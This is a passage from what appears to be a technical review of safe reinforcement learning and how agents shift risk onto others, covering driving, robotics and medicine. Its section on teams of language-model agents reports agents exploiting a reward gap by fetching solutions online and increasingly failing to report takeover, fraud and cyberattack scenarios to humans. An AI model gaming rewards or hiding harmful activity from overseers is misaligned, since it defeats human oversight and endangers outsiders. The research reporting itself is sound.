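A value function $V$ measures someone's prospects as the total reward they can expect from a given state onwards. The agent may not know who comes next or what they want, so it works with a set of possible value functions, each with a probability $P(V)$. $F$ can be the average, $\sum_V P(V)V(s')$, which rewards the agent for helping as well as for avoiding harm. $F$ can also be the lowest value in the set, which depends only on whoever would fare worst. A third option is $\sum_V P(V)\min(V(s'),V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. With this option, the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than before and gains nothing for leaving them better off.

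Earlier methods for avoiding side effects also considered the future, but only the agent's own. A method by Krakovna and colleagues rewards an agent for remaining able to complete other tasks itself. Another, Attainable Utility Preservation, penalises actions that change the agent's own ability to pursue other goals. Such an agent protects other people only to the extent that their needs resemble its own.

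Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared the two ideas in a simulated kitchen, using the average for $F$. The table gives the extra steps the learner took, then the extra steps the next cook needed.

| Task | Own reward only | Own future abilities | Others' prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
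| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad task, the remaining ingredients spoil unless the learner closes the fridge. Both methods teach it to do so, because it would need fresh ingredients too. In the peanut task, the next cook is allergic to peanuts. One step cleans the kitchen well enough for the learner, but making it safe for the next cook takes two steps of disinfecting. Only the agent that considers how the next cook will fare takes them. In the salt task, a tall learner that plans for its own return may put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook needs an extra step to reach it.

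In the peanut task, the kitchen is safe enough for the agent that measured the risk, just as a light collision with a cyclist is safe enough for a car with a self-referenced cost.

Making an agent care more about another doesn't always raise their average reward. In a larger grid world, two agents needed the same key to make a box. With the caring coefficient $\alpha_2$ at zero, the first agent left with the key and the second couldn't finish. With a small $\alpha_2$, the first agent returned the key and lost little or no reward. With a large $\alpha_2$, it also carried materials for the second agent and lost so much reward that the average for the two fell.

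Caring for one neighbour can also shift a loss onto another. Three agents cross a grid one after the other, each losing 1 point per step, and agent 2 loses 20 points if someone walks through its garden. When agent 1 gives agent 2 no weight, it takes the short path through the garden. With a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces agent 3 to take the longer path. If the fence prevents one trespass, it spares agent 2 a loss of 20 points, while the other two lose more than 50 between them. Agent 1 still builds the fence because, at a weight of 10, it counts agent 2's 20 points as 200.

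The method depends on guessing correctly what others want, and a wrong guess can make the agent harmful. The agent can also have a reason never to finish, because it is penalized for harming others only at the end. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen for the average version if every step carries a penalty, the agent doesn't discount the future and it has some way to finish. For traffic, the bigger problem is that the reward counts effects on others only once the car has finished its trip, although other drivers are on the road at the same time. A crash behind the car would count only if the final state still recorded it.

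### When a limit cancels the weight on others

Driving researchers have also made cars that move at the same time give a similar weight to others' welfare. In the 2021 merging simulation described earlier, this weight led automated cars to open a gap for a human driver, but those cars had no limit on their own risk. Such a limit can cancel the weight completely, as the earlier example of a car behind a stopped van shows.

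In that example, slowing before changing lanes earned a reward of 10, with a risk of 1.5 to the car and 1 to others. Changing lanes immediately earned 8, with a risk of 0.5 to the car and 6 to others. Suppose the designer subtracts $w$ points for each unit of risk to others.

If the car's own risk carries a fixed penalty of 4 points per unit and risk to others carries a penalty of $w$ points per unit, slowing scores $10-4\times1.5-w=4-w$ and changing at once scores $8-4\times0.5-6w=6-6w$. A modest concern for others, with $w$ above 0.4, is enough to make the car slow down.

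If the designer instead limits the car's own risk to 1, no weight is enough. As before, the car can slow in at most half of the encounters. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ rises until the two choices score the same:

$$10-w-1.5\lambda=8-6w-0.5\lambda,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=2+5w.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is 2 when the car places no weight on others. When the weight is 1, $\lambda$ rises to 7, which is enough to offset the concern for others, so the car still changes lanes at once in half of the encounters. Waiting behind the van doesn't help, because it exposes the car to even more risk than slowing does.

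Changing a weight in the reward can only affect which policy the agent learns among those the limit allows. To change the outcome in this example, the designer has to loosen the limit on the car's own risk, turn it into a fixed penalty, or replace it with a limit on a cost that includes the risk to other people. Li and Okhrin's ethical cost, described earlier, is an example of the last option.

### A limit for every learner

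*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced the MACPO algorithm mentioned earlier, which trains agents that share one reward but have separate safety limits. The amount counted against an agent's limit at each step depends on the situation and on its own action. Other agents affect this amount through the situations they create. For example, a car that runs a red light may not endanger other cars immediately, but the traffic it causes may create a hazard soon after.

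In each round of training, MACPO puts the agents in a random order and updates them one at a time. Each agent looks for a new policy that raises the shared reward, given the new policies of the agents before it. The new policy must keep the agent's own predicted cost below its limit and stay close to its old policy. MACPO measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities move further apart.

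The guarantee rests on a bound. If $\pi$ is the team's old policy and $\bar\pi$ the new one, then agent $i$'s expected cost satisfies

$$J^i(\bar\pi)\le J^i(\pi)+L^i(\bar\pi^i)+\nu^i\sum_{h=1}^{n}D(\pi^h,\bar\pi^h).$$

$L^i$ estimates how agent $i$'s own policy change will affect its cost. The last term allows for the error in that estimate, including the effects of every other agent's policy change. If the agents start within their limits and carry out the procedure exactly, the shared reward never falls and every agent's expected cost stays within its limit in every round.

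This guarantee requires very small steps. The factor $\nu^i$ is $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest amount by which a single action can change the agent's expected cost. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and a largest change of 1, $\nu^i$ is 39,600. To keep the last term below 0.1, the agents' divergences would have to sum to less than about 0.0000025.

The practical version of MACPO therefore takes larger steps. It limits the average divergence instead of the largest one, replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations, and has a recovery step that lowers the cost if an update breaks the limit. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) notes that sampling errors and these approximations remove any guarantee that each run will stay within the limits. Even the exact version of MACPO guarantees this only for an average over runs. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that MACPO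 requires a lot of computation. Gu and colleagues also offer a method that requires less, MAPPO-Lagrangian, which gives each cost a multiplier but doesn't guarantee that the limits hold.

The bound also shows how little the agents consider one another's safety. $L^i$ covers only agent $i$'s own cost, so an agent doesn't estimate how its new behaviour will affect its teammates. It protects them by changing slowly, which can prevent new harm but gives no agent a reason to help. If agent 2 has broken its limit and only agent 1 can fix this by moving out of the way, agent 1's cost constraint won't make it move. Teng and colleagues' method for merging cars, described earlier, handles this better because it estimates how each combination of actions would change every controlled car's risk.

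Gu and colleagues tested their two algorithms on simulated robots whose body parts were controlled by different agents. For example, one agent might control two legs of an ant-like robot while another controlled the other two. The robots had to move without crashing into areas marked as unsafe. In another task, two robot arms had to fit a peg into a hole. Both algorithms reduced measured unsafe behavior to zero or nearly zero, even when they started with unsafe policies. Three algorithms that weren't designed to respect the safety limits often violated them. One of these, HAPPO, earned at least as much reward as any other method on every task.

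The costs in these tests hardly measure harm to others. When one agent's leg hits a wall, it damages the body that all the agents share. The tests include no pedestrian or rival robot that an agent could shift danger onto, so a cost of zero shows that the algorithm can enforce several limits at once, but not that it makes agents considerate. The algorithm allows each agent several costs, so one of them could measure danger to a bystander, and the bound would then cover that danger too.

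### Moving so that a neighbour stays safe

The missing reason to help can come from a control barrier function. This is a function $h$ of the state that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The usual rule is that the agent may choose only actions for which

$$\dot h+\alpha h\ge0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. While the margin $h$ is large, it may shrink quickly. At the edge it may not shrink at all, so the agent never crosses it. Unlike the limit in a CMDP, this rule holds at every moment and not just on average.

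*Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extended the rule to agents whose movements affect one another. In its simplest example, two agents move along a line, and a formation rule pushes them to be 1.4 apart. Agent 2 must stay within 0.5 of the centre, but only agent 1 can depart from the formation rule. They start at −0.3 and 0.3. If agent 1 keeps to the formation rule, both drift outwards and settle at −0.7 and 0.7, which puts agent 2 outside its safe region.

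An ordinary barrier rule for agent 2 can't prevent this, because agent 1's action doesn't appear in it. Agent 1's action changes its own speed, which changes the distance between the two, and only then does agent 2's speed change. Butler and colleagues therefore apply the rule twice. They define a second function and require it to stay positive too:

$$h_2^+=\dot h_2+\alpha h_2,\qquad \dot h_2^+ +\beta h_2^+\ge0.$$

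The second condition includes agent 1's action. With the study's settings, agent 1 must at first add at least 6.7 units of speed away from agent 2, on top of the 2 units the formation rule gives it. In the simulation, agent 1 moved away fast enough to reach the full distance before agent 2 got to the edge.

Agent 2 resembles the cyclist on the narrow street. It can't protect itself and doesn't learn, but it has a safety condition that another agent must satisfy. The method could also cover the ladder example if the blue car's safety function included its distance to the van. The grey car would then have to avoid actions that force the blue car into the van, even if the grey car never touches either vehicle. To do this, it would need to predict how the blue car will respond, but a human driver doesn't follow a known formula as agent 2 does.

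When both agents must stay safe and both can act, their conditions may conflict. Butler and colleagues borrow a rule from biology for this. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for costly help to a relative can spread if $rB\ge C$, where $C$ is the cost to the helper, $B$ the benefit to the relative and $r$ how closely the two are related. In the version for safety, relatedness depends on how urgently each agent needs protection:

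$$w_i=\frac{\eta_i}{h_i},\qquad r_{ij}=\frac{w_j}{w_i},\qquad \sum_{j\ne i}r_{ij}B_{ij}\ge C_i.$$

$C_i$ is how much an action takes from agent $i$'s own safety condition, $B_{ij}$ is how much it adds to neighbour $j$'s, and the designer can use $\eta_i$ to give some agents priority. An agent with a small safety margin $h_i$ has a large weight. If agent 1 has a margin of 0.08, agent 2 has a margin of 0.02 and neither has priority, $r_{12}$ is 4. Agent 1 may then give up to 4 units of its own safety for each unit agent 2 gains.

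The agents still have to satisfy their own safety conditions, so they give up only the margin they can spare. A filter picks the actions closest to what the agents would otherwise have done, and each agent computes its part by exchanging messages with its neighbours and their neighbours. Butler and colleagues prove that an agent whose weight is far greater than that of the agents around it has at least as many safe actions to choose from as it would without the rule. In a simulation with $\eta_1=1$ and $\eta_2=1000$, agent 2 had a wider choice, and both agents stayed safe.

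These simulations involve two cooperative agents on a line. On a road, the weights could reward the wrong behaviour. A driver who habitually leaves tiny gaps has a small $h$, so careful drivers nearby would keep giving up some of their own margins to make room. The reckless driver could then leave even smaller gaps. Butler and colleagues say that designers can choose other weights. One remedy would be to base them on how easily a person could be hurt, which would favour a cyclist over a tailgating driver.

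### A shared risk score

In *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) added a supervisor, which they call a gatekeeper, to each car without changing the driving policies. The gatekeeper can switch its car between a "Hotshot" style, which tailgates and changes lanes aggressively, and a "Defensive" style, which keeps its distance.

Every five steps, the gatekeeper simulates 128 possible futures, each ten steps long, and calculates a risk score:

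$$G=\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal L_t].$$

The loss $\mathcal L_t$ is the negative of the car's reward at step $t$. The full theory, which comes from work on how brains predict their surroundings, adds a term for uncertainty. Walters and colleagues drop this term because their gatekeepers can see the whole simulation, so the score is an expected loss that gives later steps less weight.

The reward has three parts. A car earns most near its target speed, loses a fixed amount in a collision, and earns a defensive-driving reward that shrinks as other vehicles come close:

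$$R_D(j)=R_{\max}-k\sum_i\frac{w_{ij}^2+\zeta}{2^{m}d_{ij}}.$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between cars $i$ and $j$, $m$ is how many lanes apart they are, and $w_{ij}$ is the speed at which they are closing on each other. The constant $k$ scales the penalty, and $\zeta$ adds a little for being near another car at all. Doubling the closing speed quadruples the part of the penalty that depends on it, and each lane of separation halves the whole term.

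The closing speed is the same for both cars in a pair, whichever is in front. If the grey car moves into the blue car's path, the grey car's defensive reward falls because the blue car is approaching fast from behind. Many measures of a car's own safety ignore danger from behind.

Each gatekeeper then replaces its score with the average for its neighbourhood. The average could capture harm that the other methods miss. For example, the gap between the blue car and the van affects the blue car's score but not the grey car's. If the blue car also has a gatekeeper, averaging includes some of that danger in the grey car's score. A gatekeeper switches to Defensive when the average rises above 2.2 and back to Hotshot when it falls below 1.8.

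The average can also be low when one car is in danger. Suppose one car has a score of 6 and its four neighbours have 0.5 each. The average is 1.6, so none of them switches to Defensive, even though the first car's own score would have made it switch. The highest score in the neighbourhood would be a safer trigger, though it would make cars drive defensively more often.

Walters and colleagues simulated each set-up 1,200 times on a highway with 24 vehicles, 12 of them background traffic. When all 12 of the others had gatekeepers, they crashed far less than cars that always drove in the Hotshot style. For the first half of the run, they crashed about as rarely as cars that always drove defensively, while keeping close to Hotshot speeds, but after that they crashed more often than the defensive cars. When only four cars had gatekeepers, there were slightly fewer crashes than with Hotshot driving.

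Walters and colleagues conclude that gatekeepers make the road safer for everyone, even when few cars have them, but their experiment doesn't establish this. The crash count covers the studied cars and leaves out collisions among the background traffic, so it can't show whether vehicles without gatekeepers became safer. Walters and colleagues also didn't test gatekeepers that used only their own car's score, so we can't tell whether averaging helped. Driving defensively when danger is near would prevent crashes even if each gatekeeper used only its own car's score.

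All the cars also started from a driving model whose lane-change rule is meant to limit how hard other vehicles must brake. The Hotshot style uses the same rule but accepts more aggressive lane changes. A learned policy that starts without this consideration for other vehicles might leave a gatekeeper with more to correct.

### Teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a model like those behind chatbots to plan, write code and operate software. Companies increasingly run these agents in teams, and their training raises the same question about whose harm counts.

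Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a team with a single shared reward. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists. All of them run on the same model and communicate through a message board. The reward for a task is the sum

$$R=\sum_k\sum_t r_{k,t}$$

over every agent $k$ and every piece of text $t$ that it produces. Training then gives each agent the same credit for the result, without estimating who contributed what.

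This reward counts people outside the team only if the score for a task happens to include them. Zarov and colleagues added penalties for faulty commands and for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed, but none for harm to outsiders. For tasks such as growing an investment, they used a version of the reward that makes the team more cautious about ruin. That caution protects the team's own wealth, so it is the financial equivalent of a self-referenced cost.

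The training also showed that such teams readily exploit gaps in the reward. In some programming tasks, agents could find the correct solution in the project's stored history. After the engineers removed it, agents in 24 of 66 sessions in one audit fetched the project or its fix from the internet. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. Nobody outside the team was hurt, and single agents exploit rewards too, but the episode suggests that a team would also find ways to shift risk onto outsiders if doing so raised its score and carried no penalty.

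Zarov and colleagues tracked the agents' behaviour over the 200 steps of training. In one game, training made the agents much less hostile to outsiders without making them more generous. Eight agents in two teams divided tokens among themselves, their own team, a pool for everyone and attacks on the other team. They used 56 per cent of the tokens for attacks at step 50, about 2 per cent by step 150 and 10 to 12 per cent at the end. They mostly kept the tokens they saved or gave them to their own team, and the pool for everyone never received more than 1 per cent.

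Three other scenarios asked whether agents would take part in something harmful and whether they would report it to a human.

| Scenario | Took part | Reported at step 50 | Reported at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from a human committee | Nobody | All runs | At most 7% of runs |
| Signing a false safety report for a dangerous product | At most 1% of agents | 68% of agents | 53% of agents |
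| Joining a cyberattack | Nobody | 77% of runs | No runs |

In the product scenario, reporting dropped to about 37 per cent and then recovered, so the fall isn't statistically significant. In the other two scenarios, reporting fell early and stayed low. Zarov and colleagues suspect that agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded them for contacting anyone outside the team. They didn't train an agent on its own on the same tasks for comparison, so the shared reward may not be the cause.

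An agent can refuse to take part in harm and still leave people unprotected. An engineer who won't sign the false report avoids contributing to the harm, but customers may still end up with a product that could catch fire. The agents would score almost perfectly on a measure of their own conduct at every step of training, but their score on a measure of the danger to customers would depend on whether anyone warned the regulator.

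In one scenario, agents can protect themselves at their teammates' expense. Eight crew members are trapped with enough air for six. Unless two leave, to certain death, everyone may die. An agent that stays improves its own chances but shifts risk onto the rest by using air they need. In all 270 runs up to step 190, enough agents left in time. At step 200, the crew ran out of air in 2 of 30 runs. The agents had drawn lots, but most of those chosen refused to go and nobody took their place.

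Enforcement mattered in another game, in which agents could contribute to a common fund. When they could punish those who gave too little, they contributed 94 to 97 per cent of their money throughout training. Without punishment, contributions fell from 81 per cent at step 100 to 31 per cent at step 150, then recovered to about half. People outside a team usually can't punish it this way. If the pattern carries over, they can't rely on the team's voluntary restraint and would need a regulator, a liability rule or a penalty in the training itself.

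None of these scenarios lets a team lower its own risk by moving it to outsiders. A direct test could put a team in charge of a simulated food warehouse and limit its losses from spoiled stock. The team could meet the limit by inspecting deliveries more carefully, or by quickly shipping doubtful food to customers. Researchers would train one team with the limit and another without it, then measure the risk shifted to customers by comparing how many fell ill. They could train a third team with a limit that also counted customers' illnesses, to test whether this prevents the shift.

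Good results on existing safety tests would be weak evidence of how such a team would behave. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, examined 40 benchmarks and found that the field pays more attention to outside dangers, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page, than to dangers that arise from an agent's own goals, such as shifting risk to meet a limit. They also ran twelve models through four benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks agreed on which models were safer. The rankings scored 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

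## Deciding which harms an agent caused

A limit that counts customers' illnesses would be hard to apply to the team running the food warehouse, because some customers would fall ill whatever the team did. Similarly, a limit that counts every injury near a self-driving car would include those caused by a drunk driver who runs into it at a red light, but a limit that counts only the car's own collisions would leave out the crash when the blue car swerves out of its way and hits the van. Both limits lack a baseline for comparing what happened with what would have happened if the car had behaved differently.

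In an example with invented numbers, people near the car suffer 3 units of harm per 10,000 trips on a busy road whatever the car does, and its own choices can add at most 2 more. No policy can meet a limit of 2 on their total harm, so the Lagrange multiplier would keep rising. A limit of 3.5 works on that road, but on a quiet road where the unavoidable harm is 0.5, it would not restrict the harm the car adds at all. A limit of 0.5 on the *added* harm works on both roads.

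To decide which harms an agent caused, researchers compare what happened with a baseline, which they have taken from the law, a default policy or a second run of the same events. The same crash can count fully as harm the agent caused under one baseline and not at all under another.

### Fault as the baseline

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua judge a car by whether it is to blame for an accident. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of reasonable care into formulas. It has five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way when others haven't given it, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. A car that obeys these rules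 can still be in an accident but should never cause one.

The first rule depends on a safe following distance. If the rear car's speed is $v_r$ and the front car's is $v_f$, the distance is

$$d_{\min}=\Big[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\Big]_+$$

where $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The rear car takes a time $\rho$ to respond and might accelerate at up to $a$ until then. After that it brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$.

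Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values. In an illustrative case, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes half a second to respond, and may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time. It therefore covers up to 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it brakes at 4 m/s², which takes another 55 metres. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore about 40 metres, or two seconds of driving.

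When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must respond in time and keep braking until the gap is safe again. The front car only has to avoid braking harder than $b_{\max}$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the two cars never collide if both do this, and they extend the proof to lane changes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a version of the proof for cars in a line in a theorem prover, software that checks every logical step.

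RSS would probably have stopped the grey car from swerving. It requires an evasive manoeuvre to follow its other rules towards every nearby vehicle, and it treats moving in front of a driver with no room to brake as a reckless cut-in. But whether a swerve counts as reckless depends on the assumed response time. If the blue car is travelling at 25 m/s and the grey car at 20 m/s, the settings above require a gap of 72 metres. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the required gap is 113 metres. With a gap of 80 metres, the swerve would be blameless under the first setting and reckless under the second.

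### Blameless driving that adds harm

An agent can obey rules like these and still make the road more dangerous. Suppose a car approaches a red light at 20 m/s with another driver only 20 metres behind, half the safe distance. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car in front brakes early, at 4 m/s², the driver behind needs a gap of only 14 metres and stops in time. If it brakes late, at 8 m/s², the driver behind needs 38 metres and hits it.

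When the driver behind is following too closely, the car in front is blameless whether it brakes early or late. A safety cost that counts only harm the car is to blame for would be zero either way. If braking late saves time, a car trained on that cost will brake late. If it meets a tailgater once in 10,000 trips, it adds one crash per 10,000 trips, and its recorded safety cost doesn't change.

The fifth rule does not necessarily forbid this, even though the car could avoid the accident by braking gently. The rule applies only if the car can find a manoeuvre that works while the other driver carries on as before. Until that driver starts to brake, RSS predicts that they will continue at 20 m/s, and a car that has to stop at the light may have no such manoeuvre.

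Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered strengthening the front car's duty by requiring it to speed up a little when another vehicle approaches fast from behind. They rejected this because it could conflict with the duty to brake for the next car ahead. Resolving such conflicts would mean considering all the vehicles together, whereas RSS checks one pair at a time. Checking pairs makes the rules quick to compute and easier to prove safe, but chain reactions are easy to miss.

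### Why a car might answer only for its own conduct

Defenders of fault-based rules argue that a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with other vehicles on every side, cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that a rule against getting into that position would amount to "staying in the parking lot". *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) also argues that avoiding every situation in which others could cause a collision is neither possible nor meaningful. A car can guarantee only its own conduct, and if every road user guaranteed theirs, there would be no collisions.

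There are practical arguments too. A car that never made anyone else adjust their speed could hardly change lanes in dense traffic, and very defensive driving can confuse other people. Engineers can check a rule before the car goes on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that showing from mileage alone that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean driving them again.

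In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), the same three researchers had already argued for keeping safety out of the learned reward. If one manoeuvre in a million ends in a crash, the penalty for a crash has to be more than a million times the ordinary reward to have much effect on the average. Such large, rare penalties make training erratic. In their design, the car learns which manoeuvres to attempt, such as overtaking, and a separate planner that doesn't learn enforces the safety constraints.

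These are good reasons to have fault-based rules, but not to use fault as the only safety cost. The car at the red light can't guarantee that nobody will hit it, but it can brake early and make a collision less likely. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as forbidding aggressive driving but permitting assertive driving. An agent that earns reward for progress has a reason to drive as assertively as RSS permits, and the added risk falls on people who make mistakes around it. The responsibility principle in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner is milder, because it gives these people's risk less weight but never ignores it.

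### Harm compared with a default action

Blame depends on rules, but harm can also be judged by asking what would have happened to a person if the agent had done something else. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. If an agent takes action $a$ in circumstances $x$ and the outcome is $y$, the harm compared with a default action $\bar a$ is

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

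$U$ measures how well off the person is, and $y^*$ is an outcome the default might have produced. The probability is conditional on what actually happened, so the imagined case keeps the same patient, weather and bad luck. Because of the maximum, an outcome better than the default counts as no harm and can't offset harm elsewhere.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients recover, but half of the people whom Treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it. With no treatment as the default, the expected harm is 0.1 for Treatment 2 and zero for Treatment 1.

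Richens and colleagues prove that the change in expected wellbeing equals expected benefit minus expected harm. This is $0.3-0$ for Treatment 1 and $0.4-0.1$ for Treatment 2, so an agent that only maximises the average is indifferent between them. To make it prefer Treatment 1, a designer can subtract an extra penalty of $\lambda$ times the harm, where $\lambda$ here measures aversion to harm and isn't a Lagrange multiplier.

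The exported risk $X$ is also a difference between averages, so benefits to some people can cancel out harms to others. If a driving policy injures ten people a year who would have been safe and saves ten others from injury, $X$ is zero. Counterfactual harm would include the ten injuries.

### A constraint on counterfactual harm

In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) built this idea into safe reinforcement learning. They wanted to train agents that sometimes start in situations where they can't avoid harm, such as a vehicle moving too fast to stop before a wall. An ordinary constraint would penalise the agent for that crash, so theirs penalises it only for doing worse than a default policy $\mu$.

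Let $g$ be a number that is positive when the agent breaks the safety condition and larger the worse the violation. Let $G^\pi$ be the worst violation that follows from the present state under the learned policy $\pi$, with later violations discounted, and $G^\mu$ the same under the default. The harm at state $s_t$ is

$$H(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big[\,G^{\pi}-[\mathbb{E}\,G^{\mu}]_+\big]_+\Big],\qquad\text{with the constraint}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t}\gamma^tH(s_t)\Big]=0.$$

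If the learned policy leads to a crash of severity 5 and the default would have led to one of severity 3, the harm is 2. If the default would have avoided the crash, the harm is 5. If the learned policy passes close to the wall without touching it, the harm is zero, even if the default would have kept well clear. The agent can always satisfy the constraint by copying the default, so an unavoidable crash no longer makes the problem unsolvable.

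Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the simulation for 24 steps, and the program records the states, rewards and violations.
2. From each state it visited, the program simulates a few steps of the default policy with the same random disturbances, such as the same road friction. A learned estimate covers what would happen after that.
3. The program subtracts the default's violation from the agent's and keeps the difference only if it is positive.
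4. The program updates the policy to earn more reward and do less harm, with a Lagrange multiplier as the price of harm.

Vaskov and colleagues tested the method on a rover in a U-shaped corridor with uncertain grip, and on a lorry parking its trailer. By default, both vehicles braked as hard as possible while the rover steered towards the middle of the corridor and the lorry held its wheels steady. Each task had 20,000 test runs. In half of the rover's runs and 22 per cent of the lorry's, the vehicle started where the default couldn't prevent a violation. The table compares two versions of the method with the best method that used no baseline, and with a rule that the agent's average violation must be no worse than the default's. Success means reaching the goal safely from a start where the default would have stayed safe.

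| Constraint | Rover: harm | Rover: success | Lorry: harm | Lorry: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation, no baseline | 5% | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Average violation no worse than the default's | 6% | 96% | 23% | 79% |
| Amount of counterfactual harm | 5% | 96% | 11% | 93% |
| Chance of counterfactual harm | 2% | 99% | 17% | 93% |

The comparison of averages did worst with the lorry. It lets an agent crash where the default would have been safe, as long as it does better than the default elsewhere. Comparing the two policies state by state, under the same disturbances, does not allow this offsetting. The extra simulation added 5 per cent to training time for the rover and 25 per cent for the lorry.

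The ranking of the two harm constraints reversed between the tasks. In the lorry task, harm depended on the energy of the impact, so avoiding all harm sometimes required maximum braking. The learned policy picks its actions partly at random and rarely brakes that hard, so a constraint that treats any harm as a failure gave it little guidance.

Vaskov and colleagues point out that these tests had only one agent. The harm was the agent's own collisions with walls and obstacles, which is close to a self-referenced cost. The formula could also measure harm to a cyclist, but the tests included no one the agent could shift risk onto, so the results don't show whether the constraint would prevent that shift.

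### When the default itself endangers others

In traffic, using braking as the default leaves a serious gap, because harm that the default would have done never counts, however easily the agent could have avoided it. Suppose hard braking would cause the driver behind 3 units of expected harm, slowing gently 1, and swerving 5. With hard braking as the default, the agent counts as causing no harm if it brakes hard or slows gently, and 2 units if it swerves. If the agent also has a limit on its own risk, and hard braking lowers that risk, it will brake hard even though slowing gently would do the other driver less harm.

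The gap widens if the penalty adds up harm to everyone before comparing it with the default. The agent could then shift the default's 3 units of harm from the driver behind to a cyclist without penalty. Comparing each person's harm separately would prevent this.

Richens and colleagues suggest choosing the default to suit the question. They would measure the harm of a medicine against a placebo, and the harm of a negligent decision against standard clinical practice. For a car, the equivalent of standard practice is an attentive driver who watches the mirrors, rather than a machine that slams on the brakes. With that baseline, harm from unnecessary hard braking counts against the car, but designers would have to agree on how an attentive driver behaves. The agent may also sometimes be unable to do as well as that driver, which could again make the constraint impossible to satisfy.

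Vaskov and colleagues also mention a rival definition by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. It compares a person's outcome with a default level of wellbeing instead of with the result of a default action. If that level is "uninjured", an injury from hard braking could count as harm even when braking is what the agent normally does.

### How often an action leaves someone worse off

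Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, separate the frequency of harm from its size. If $Y(a)$ is a person's outcome under action $a$ and $a'$ is a reference action, then in a given state $x$

$$\text{harm rate}=P\big(Y(a)<Y(a')\mid x\big),\qquad \text{harm value}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\,Y(a')-Y(a)\}\mid x\big].$$

A policy that slightly delays a thousand drivers has a high harm rate and perhaps a low harm value, while one that occasionally kills a pedestrian could have a low harm rate and a high harm value. The method subtracts a penalty proportional to the harm rate from the outcome, then trains on the adjusted outcomes.

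In the paper's introductory example, four patients each have surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half the cases it leaves the patient worse off than medication would. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and halves the harm rate to a quarter.

Data never show what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment, so Li and colleagues have to assume how strongly a person's two outcomes are correlated. This assumption can greatly change the harm rate. Suppose the outcomes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the treatment raises the average by 1. Under their formula, the harm rate is 24 per cent if the outcomes are uncorrelated, 16 per cent if the correlation is 0.5 and zero if it is 1, since everyone then gains the same amount. The observable data are identical in all three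 cases, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations.

They did so with records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. A policy trained only on the outcome scored 6.06, with a harm rate of 0.27. Adding the penalty lowered the harm rate to between 0.07 and 0.13 and the score to between 4.9 and 5.7. Both kinds of policy did better than the treatment in the records, which scored 3.35 with a harm rate of 0.38.

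The method assumes that individuals are independent, so one patient's treatment can't affect another patient. It therefore leaves out risk that an agent shifts onto others. A traffic version would need a separate outcome for every person nearby, all depending on the same action. Unlike in medicine, researchers could use a simulator to rerun the same moment with a different action. If the simulated people respond as real ones would, researchers wouldn't have to guess the correlation between the outcomes of the two actions.

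### Unresolved and induced risk in aviation

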